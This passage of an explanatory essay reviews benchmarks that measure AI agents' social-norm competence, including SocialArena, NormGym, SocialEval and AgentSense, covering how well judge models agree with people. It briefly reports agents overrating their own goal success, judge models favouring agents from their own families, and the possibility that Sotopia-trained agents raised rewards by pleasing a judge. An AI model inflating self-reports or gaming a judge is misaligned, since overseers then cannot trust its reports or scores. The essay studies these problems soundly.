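Matching an exact label is harder than producing scores that correlate with people's. If the experts choose A and a judge answers "both are good", the judge is marked wrong, even if it would have scored A slightly higher. A small error in a score out of 10 barely lowers a correlation. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and there are no ties, Sotopia's correlation of 0.71 for goals means its judge would pick the same winner as people in about 75% of random pairs.

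Those random pairs would also be easier to judge, because one character might have failed completely and the other succeeded. SocialArena often compares two competent replies to the same remark.

Models can predict appropriateness ratings very well when the cases differ widely and the target is an average. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans how appropriate various acts were, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were closer to those averages than any participant's own ratings were. The comparison favored the model somewhat, since it had to predict the average while the participants gave their own views. The model also made some large errors, such as estimating 2.73 out of 9 for reading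 in church, which people rated 6.43 on average. Knowing broad norms like these doesn't help much in choosing between two tactful replies to Jamie.

A judge that is often wrong about single comparisons may still rank models correctly. Suppose people prefer one model's replies to another's in 70% of comparisons, a gap of 147 Elo points. If a judge reverses the human choice 30% of the time at random, it will prefer the better model in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of comparisons. The gap shrinks to 56 points, but the order stays the same. *JudgeArena* (2026) tests this on general chatbot answers by replacing human votes with a judge's and comparing the resulting ratings with those from human votes. Wang and colleagues do not report such a test for SocialArena. The test would also show whether the judges' errors favored particular models.

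Better instructions might also help judge models. The LoSoNA judge, which was given each norm in writing and chose between only two verdicts, agreed with its auditor 85% of the time. SocialArena's annotators received detailed guidelines, worked examples and feedback. The published prompt for judge models illustrates three principles with a couple's argument but omits several of the annotators' rules, including the one about compromises that cause trouble later. Some of the gap may therefore come from training that only the annotators received.

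Training a judge on human ratings can also work. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 29,214 ratings in which native Arabic speakers judged how appropriate chatbot answers were. They trained a scoring model on the ratings for five chatbots and tested it on a sixth, repeating this so that each of the six was tested once. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the average human scores.

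Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes to SocialArena's low agreement. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the judges confused A with B, how often they misjudged ties, or whether they did better in English or Chinese. Researchers would answer part of the question by giving the judges the annotators' full guidelines, showing them each pair in both orders and reporting ties separately.

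### What human votes leave out

Human votes are the best available standard for SocialArena, but majority rule hides much of the disagreement among voters. About 57% of the comparisons that Wang and colleagues kept were decided two to one, and these count as much as unanimous ones. The 8.3% they discarded probably include many of the hardest cases.

Some of this disagreement is reasoned rather than careless. In the Arabic study, three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and pairs of raters were within a point of each other 74.1% of the time. Each of the 50 most divisive answers got a 1 from one rater and a 5 from another, and there were coherent reasons behind almost all of these splits. Raters often differed over whether a good answer should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or describe several views evenly. Averaging the 1 and the 5 gives a 3, which matches neither rater's opinion.

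Annotators also saw only one reply, so they had to guess how the other character would react. For example, a generous offer can look excellent until the other character exploits it. Raters who see a full episode can tell whether an approach worked, but they must separate the agent's skill from its partner's behavior. Wang and colleagues chose single replies mainly because longer conversations cost more to annotate.

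All the annotators were native speakers of English or Chinese, in roughly equal numbers, but the researchers do not report the two groups' votes separately, so readers can't tell whether the groups voted differently. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how they could. Giving somebody a clock is harmless in itself, but it is taboo in Chinese culture because the phrase for it sounds like the one for attending a funeral. If a character in SocialArena gave a colleague a clock, the winner might depend on which annotators voted.

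The size of such differences depends on the subject. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 everyday acts in 10 settings. Societies ranked the 150 combinations in much the same order, and the differences between them were relatively small but systematic. Societies that put more weight on care and liberty than on purity and loyalty were more permissive overall, but stricter about inconsiderate behavior. The Arabic study covered more divisive subjects, chosen because Arab and Western expectations differ on them. SocialArena probably falls between the two, since it excludes trivial disputes and requires something the characters care about.

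Small studies also suggest that groups can prefer different replies to the same message. In *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026), nine Chinese and three Japanese speakers ranked three kinds of reply in ten matched scenarios. The two groups ranked the same kind first in five scenarios, when between three and four would be expected by chance. This is weak evidence about culture because there were only three Japanese raters and each group read a version in its own language.

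*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that people's preferences also vary widely within countries. In the study, 15,000 people in five countries chose among replies that reflected different values, such as religious and secular ones. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, the values in their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. SocialArena annotators can choose only between the two replies they see, so if both models give secular advice, a vote can't show that the annotator wanted something religious.

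Replacing the annotators with judge models would probably hide more of these differences. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four leading models to predict the average ratings in the 90-society survey. On average, the models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models also had trouble identifying which societies were stricter about a given act, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary acts such as talking.

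When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's US estimates were the second closest. A judge model given a scenario with no stated culture may therefore apply something close to its idea of American norms. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. The survey participants were mostly students rather than a representative sample, but a separate test with GPT-5 suggested that this does not explain the poor predictions.

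Wang and colleagues plan a public website where people can post their own social dilemmas and vote on the replies. This could bring in more cultures and more realistic situations. But visitors would not have the annotators' training, so they would vote for the replies they liked, which may not be the ones that best followed a shared set of rules.

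## NormGym and scoring by the simulation's own rules

SocialArena's annotators often disagreed about which of two replies was better, and judge models matched the experts less than half the time. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing the norm into the simulation's code, so the program records each violation. In NormGym, Li and colleagues do this with norms about moving around a shared space. They test whether a newcomer can work out a community's hidden norm from how its members behave and what they are penalized for.

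### One norm, from learning to testing

Each simulation takes place on a grid laid out as a café, a library, a hospital or one of seven other public places. Six to ten agents share the grid, each wearing an orange, green or blue shirt that shows its social group. The model being tested controls one agent, the newcomer, and a path-planning program controls the others. At each step, an agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or waits.

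Suppose the hidden norm is that nobody may leave the café through the bottom door. The newcomer's task is to go to a seat and then leave through any door. Nothing blocks the bottom door, but an agent that uses it gets a red X that everyone can see for one step. This mark is a *sanction*, a visible penalty or sign of disapproval for breaking a norm. Most of the other agents know the norm and use the other doors. At least one doesn't know it, so the newcomer may see another agent break it.

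The learning phase lasts 200 steps, and the newcomer starts a new task whenever it finishes one. At each step, the model sees a picture of the café and a list of positions, chooses a move, and writes its best guess at the norm. Its memory holds the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps when it received a sanction.

The researchers then freeze the last guess and test the newcomer in six new episodes, three in the café and three in a place it has not seen. A test ends when the newcomer finishes its task or after 100 steps. The researchers arrange the starting positions and goals so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Otherwise, the newcomer could pass just because its task gave it no reason to do so. In the café example, they send the newcomer to a seat at the bottom right, close to the forbidden door.

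The model can't rewrite its guess during a test, but it remembers what it has seen since the test began. All the other agents now follow the norm, so a newcomer with a poor guess might sometimes pass by copying them.

### Fifty arbitrary norms

A model that waits its turn in a shop may be reproducing a norm from its training data. To test learning rather than recall, Li and colleagues invented 50 norms, in four families, that could not have been in any model's training data. These norms are arbitrary, but Leibo and colleagues argue that many real norms are too.

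| Family | Norms | What the norm concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where an agent may go | Everyone must leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may act | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | How agents line up with one another | The queue goes one step right, then straight away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Who gets a shared resource | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right |

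The program stores each norm as a condition and checks it after every move, so no rater has to interpret anything. If the norm bans a zone, a move is permissible when the new cell is outside that zone. If agents must wait a turn after every move, a move is permissible when the agent stood still on the previous turn.

### Joint success and why it differs from an average

The main measure is *joint success*. An episode counts only if the newcomer completes the whole task and never breaks the norm:

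joint success = 1 if T = 1 and V = 0, and 0 otherwise

T is the share of the task's two goals that the newcomer completed, and V is the number of violations it committed. Unlike in Sotopia's averaged score, completing goals can't offset a violation here.

Suppose one agent completes every task but breaks the norm every time, while another stands still and never breaks the norm. Averaging task completion and norm compliance would give both agents 50%, whereas joint success gives both 0%.

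Penalties can lead agents to stand still most of the time. Li and colleagues also trained simple agents by trial and error, giving them 10 points for each goal and deducting 0.1 for each step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for a violation. An agent that stands still for 100 steps loses 10 points, half the penalty for one violation. Without the penalties for violations and collisions, one version of these agents had 100% task success in the café. With them, its task success fell to 10.7%. It waited on 55% of its steps, and in 19% of episodes it did nothing else. Joint success hardly changed, at 6.7% without the penalties and 8.0% with them. Although the program detected violations perfectly, the agent mainly learned from the penalties to avoid acting.

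Joint success is all-or-nothing, so one norm violation counts the same as twenty, and a newcomer that reaches its seat but not the door gets no credit. It also leaves out collisions, in which an agent walks into an occupied cell and can push the occupant aside. The program counts these separately from norm violations, so a newcomer could push a bystander aside on the way to its seat and still achieve joint success.

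### Results for the models tested

The table gives the main results. Task success includes half credit for completing one of the two goals.

| Agent | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new place | Task success in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
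| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Newer models exist than the ones Li and colleagues tested, so a current model might score higher than 55.3%. Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café.

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when its prompt stated the norm. It could usually follow a stated norm, so most of its failures came from failing to infer it. The scores fell only slightly in new places, which suggests that what the stronger models had learned did not depend on the café's layout.

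Claude Opus 5's 11-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than it would be with 150 independent café tests per model. Each model had one learning phase per norm, and the three café tests for that norm all depended on the same final guess. The ranking also varied by type of norm. Opus passed 66.7% of the coordination tests and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 20.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation, at 48.5% to 30.3%.

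The human figure shows whether people can solve the tasks at all, which is what the researchers wanted to know. It doesn't show that a typical person beats these models, because it counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, which makes an average of four attempts per norm. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the best of four would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, so a p of only 0.41 would give 88%.

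Models also miss familiar norms, which often have a purpose that helps people guess them, so the norms' arbitrariness may not fully explain why models did poorly. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed three models pictures of everyday scenes and asked them to plan actions toward an ordinary goal. Each scene made a norm relevant, such as using a crosswalk or asking before taking somebody's belongings, but the instructions didn't mention it. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in 24.7% and did both in 20.3%. When the norm was to wash a used dish, they reached the goal 64.7% of the time but never complied.

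Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. As in LoSoNA's group chats, some models could comply but failed to detect that a norm applied. Even with the exact rule, joint success was only 50.6%, partly because models sometimes followed the norm and then failed to reach the goal.

### Learning from their own violations

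In NormGym, the stronger models' guesses about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then stalled, although the models kept breaking it and receiving sanctions. Guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one learning phase, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this guess from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 unsanctioned moves that contradicted it, and revised it only when it received a sanction itself.

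Most people who tried the tasks said they had relied on watching others, or equally on others' violations and their own. If this weakness is real, it is serious, because a newcomer who can learn only by giving offense is a burden on the community.

Part of it may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. The published prompts include text saying when the model has received a sanction, and its memory keeps some of those steps. Sanctions on other agents appear only as a red X in the current picture. A model that reads text better than pictures would then seem to learn mainly from its own mistakes. The researchers could test this by describing every agent's sanctions in the text and keeping them all in memory. However, the setup doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked so many compliant moves, since the text listed the other agents' positions.

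Copying the background agents doesn't seem to explain the models' successes. The researchers took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test and gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still passed every test for six of the eight. For one of the other two, it treated the pauses as queueing and missed the real norm, which concerned a door.

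Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful version was trained to choose permissible moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its joint success in the café rose from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 tests). It improved much more on the exercises, from 53.4% to 83.6% on judging moves and from 26.0% to 56.9% on choosing them.

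The program graded these exercises, so the model could not have raised its reward by pleasing a judge, as agents trained on Sotopia's scores may have done. But an exact reward doesn't ensure that practice on part of a task improves performance on the whole task. After training, the model still hardly changed its guess when shown what happened to others.

### A judge model for stated beliefs

The program detects whether a newcomer broke the norm, but it can't evaluate the newcomer's written guess, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge to compare each guess with the true norm and score it from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (the same rule in other words). With seven models, 50 norms and 200 steps, it made 70,000 judgments. The finding that models learn mostly from their own violations depends on these scores, but the joint success figures don't.

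To check the judge, 30 people each reviewed ten guesses. They saw the true norm, the guess, and the judge's score and explanation, then rated how much they agreed with the judge. They agreed or strongly agreed in 69.7% of cases, were neutral in 16.7% and disagreed in 13.7%.

This is weaker evidence than independent rating. Somebody who has just read a plausible argument for a 5 may accept it, even if they would have given a 3 on their own. The answers also can't be used to calculate a correlation or a kappa, because only the judge scored the guesses. GPT-5.6 Sol was also rating its own guesses along with those of six other models, and this check was not designed to detect self-preference. A better test would hide the judge's scores and have two people rate each guess separately.

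The judge also sorted the rules in each model's final guesses, and 43% of the rules Claude Opus 5 stated were spurious. For one queueing norm, Opus described the queue correctly but added an exit route and areas to avoid, neither of which the norm required. Joint success doesn't penalize such mistakes unless they prevent the newcomer from finishing or lead it to break the real norm. A newcomer could therefore pass while needlessly avoiding half the room, which people in a real café might find odd.

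### SocialEval and outcomes written in advance

Movement on a grid is easy to check, but most social conduct involves talking. *SOCIALEVAL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes conversations checkable by having screenwriters decide the consequences beforehand. The screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories in Chinese, which the researchers translated into English. At each turning point, the model chooses what the main character says from about two options, and its choice determines the next scene. The writers marked every ending as a success or a failure for that character's goal, so scoring only requires looking up the ending.

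In one story, three bullies corner Ming Qin in a school restroom and demand money. If he hands it over and begs them to let him go, he escapes for the moment and can seek help. If he threatens to call a teacher, they beat him and take the money anyway. Later choices include telling a trusted teacher, asking his father to let him move away, and gathering friends for revenge.

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached a successful ending in 47.1% of the Chinese stories and 45.7% of the English ones. Graduate students averaged 61.8% and 55.2%, though each tried only 14 stories. The researchers also looked at stories where a model failed and a person succeeded, and compared the points where their choices differed. At those points, people picked a positive remark 38% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o seems to have stayed friendly in some situations where friendliness led to failure.

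This method moves the subjective judgment from the rater to the writer. Real bullies might back down when a boy threatens to call a teacher, but in this story they never do. A model loses points if it predicts different reactions from the ones the writers imagined, and checking the scoring later would not reveal the disagreement.

A fixed menu also leaves out what the agent would have said on its own. When the researchers let models write the next line freely, people found a similar line on the menu in 67% of the Chinese cases and 60% of the English ones. For GPT-4o in Chinese, the figure was 75%, and the model had chosen the similar line in 87% of those cases, so its free reply matched its menu choice about 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.87). A story has five or six turning points on average, so a free conversation would often leave the script before the end.

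A character can also reach a successful ending without behaving well. In the twenty stories that involve harming others' interests, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded only 28.0% of the time in Chinese, compared with 54.3% in the cooperative and helpful stories. The students' rate fell much less, from 64.9% to 51.3%. The model may be less skilled in hostile situations, or it may avoid lines that hurt people, and SocialEval counts both as failure. A second score for conduct, combined with the ending in the same way as joint success, would distinguish the two.

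### AgentSense and questions after the conversation

In *AgentSense*, Mou, Liang and colleagues (2025) let agents talk freely and questioned them afterward. They built 1,225 scenarios from film and television scripts, replacing the original characters so that models would not recognize the plots. Each character has one or more goals, and some also have private information. After about 15 turns, the researchers ask yes-or-no questions about whether each character reached each goal. They ask the character itself, the other characters, and three judge models that have read the conversation.

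Agents tend to overrate themselves. Agents running on Mistral-7B said they had reached 95.2% of their goals, while the other characters put the figure at 87.3% and the majority of the judges at 82.4%. For Llama 2 70B, the agents' own figure was 85.7% and the judges' was 45.5%. Asking the other characters is useful in principle, since they know whether the agent persuaded or comforted them, but in these tests they ran on the same model as the agent, so they may have shared its errors.

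The judges were not very reliable. On 584 of these questions, GPT-4o agreed with the human answers 82% of the time, and the other two judges agreed 79% and 74% of the time. Raw accuracy also overstates a judge's reliability if most of the right answers are "yes". Mou and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o and Qwen judges tended to favor agents from their own families, but they did not check whether those agents had done better.

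Private information is easier to score because there is a correct answer to check against. In one example, a character has found a photo of a friend in a gym, and the friend is hiding that she has joined a gym course. After they talk, the first character answers a multiple-choice question about the secret. The answer is evidence of how well both characters did, since the first character should have to guess if the friend kept her secret well.

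GPT-4o agents answered 76.9% of such questions correctly. But GPT-4o scored 62% in a separate test before any conversation, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Anyone holding the photo could guess the gym course, for example. The conversation therefore added only about 15 points, and a correct answer is weak evidence that the friend revealed anything. Even so, subtracting the pre-conversation score gives a more reliable measure of leaked secrets than Sotopia's, where the judge agreed poorly with people.

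### Tact, tone and conflicting norms

When a program can detect the conduct in question, it has large advantages over a judge. It applies the same standard to every agent, can't favor responses written in its own style as a model judge can, and is as accurate on the thousandth episode as on the first.

Most of what people call appropriate can't be reduced to conditions that a program can check. NormGym's agents never speak, so the newcomer can't be rude, and a sanction is always immediate, public and correct. In real life, disapproval may be a short silence, and the person who disapproves may be wrong. Jacniacki and Bilski include a group chat whose members respond to bad exam results with dark one-line jokes instead of sympathy. A program could confirm that a newcomer's reply is one line long, but somebody has to understand the reply to tell whether it is a dark joke or plain cruelty.

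Researchers can use code to score whatever it can check and leave the rest to a judge. In NormAct, code scores seven of the eleven types of task completely. In the other four, GPT-4o-mini interprets what the agent says. It agreed with a human annotator on 238 of 240 outputs, though only one person checked it. That is much higher agreement than the judges of whole conversations described earlier reached, probably in part because GPT-4o-mini was applying fixed criteria to short outputs.

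A check that a paper calls coded or "ground-truth" may still depend on a model's judgment. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the "ground-truth" violation detector is a prompted language model that reads the norms and an agent's recent actions, then returns 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 for none. Its verdicts may be good, but they can contain the same errors as any other language model judge's.

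Conflicts between norms are even harder to score. NormGym has one hidden norm at a time, so following it is never the wrong choice. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town where a fire breaks out and the way to safety crosses a road with a red light. A program that checks only for crossing on red would fail an agent that escapes and pass one that waits beside the fire.

Their agents decide whether to break a rule by estimating whether the violation is legitimate. They consider whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether a permitted action would work as well. An agent may cross on red to escape the fire, but it should not take an unattended bike on the way. If the legitimacy score falls below a threshold that depends on the agent's personality, the agent must comply. A language model supplies both the score and the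 threshold, so the method brings back the kind of judgment that coded rules were supposed to replace. The researchers could instead code an exception for fires, but they would also need exceptions for floods and for drivers whom a traffic officer waves through a red light.
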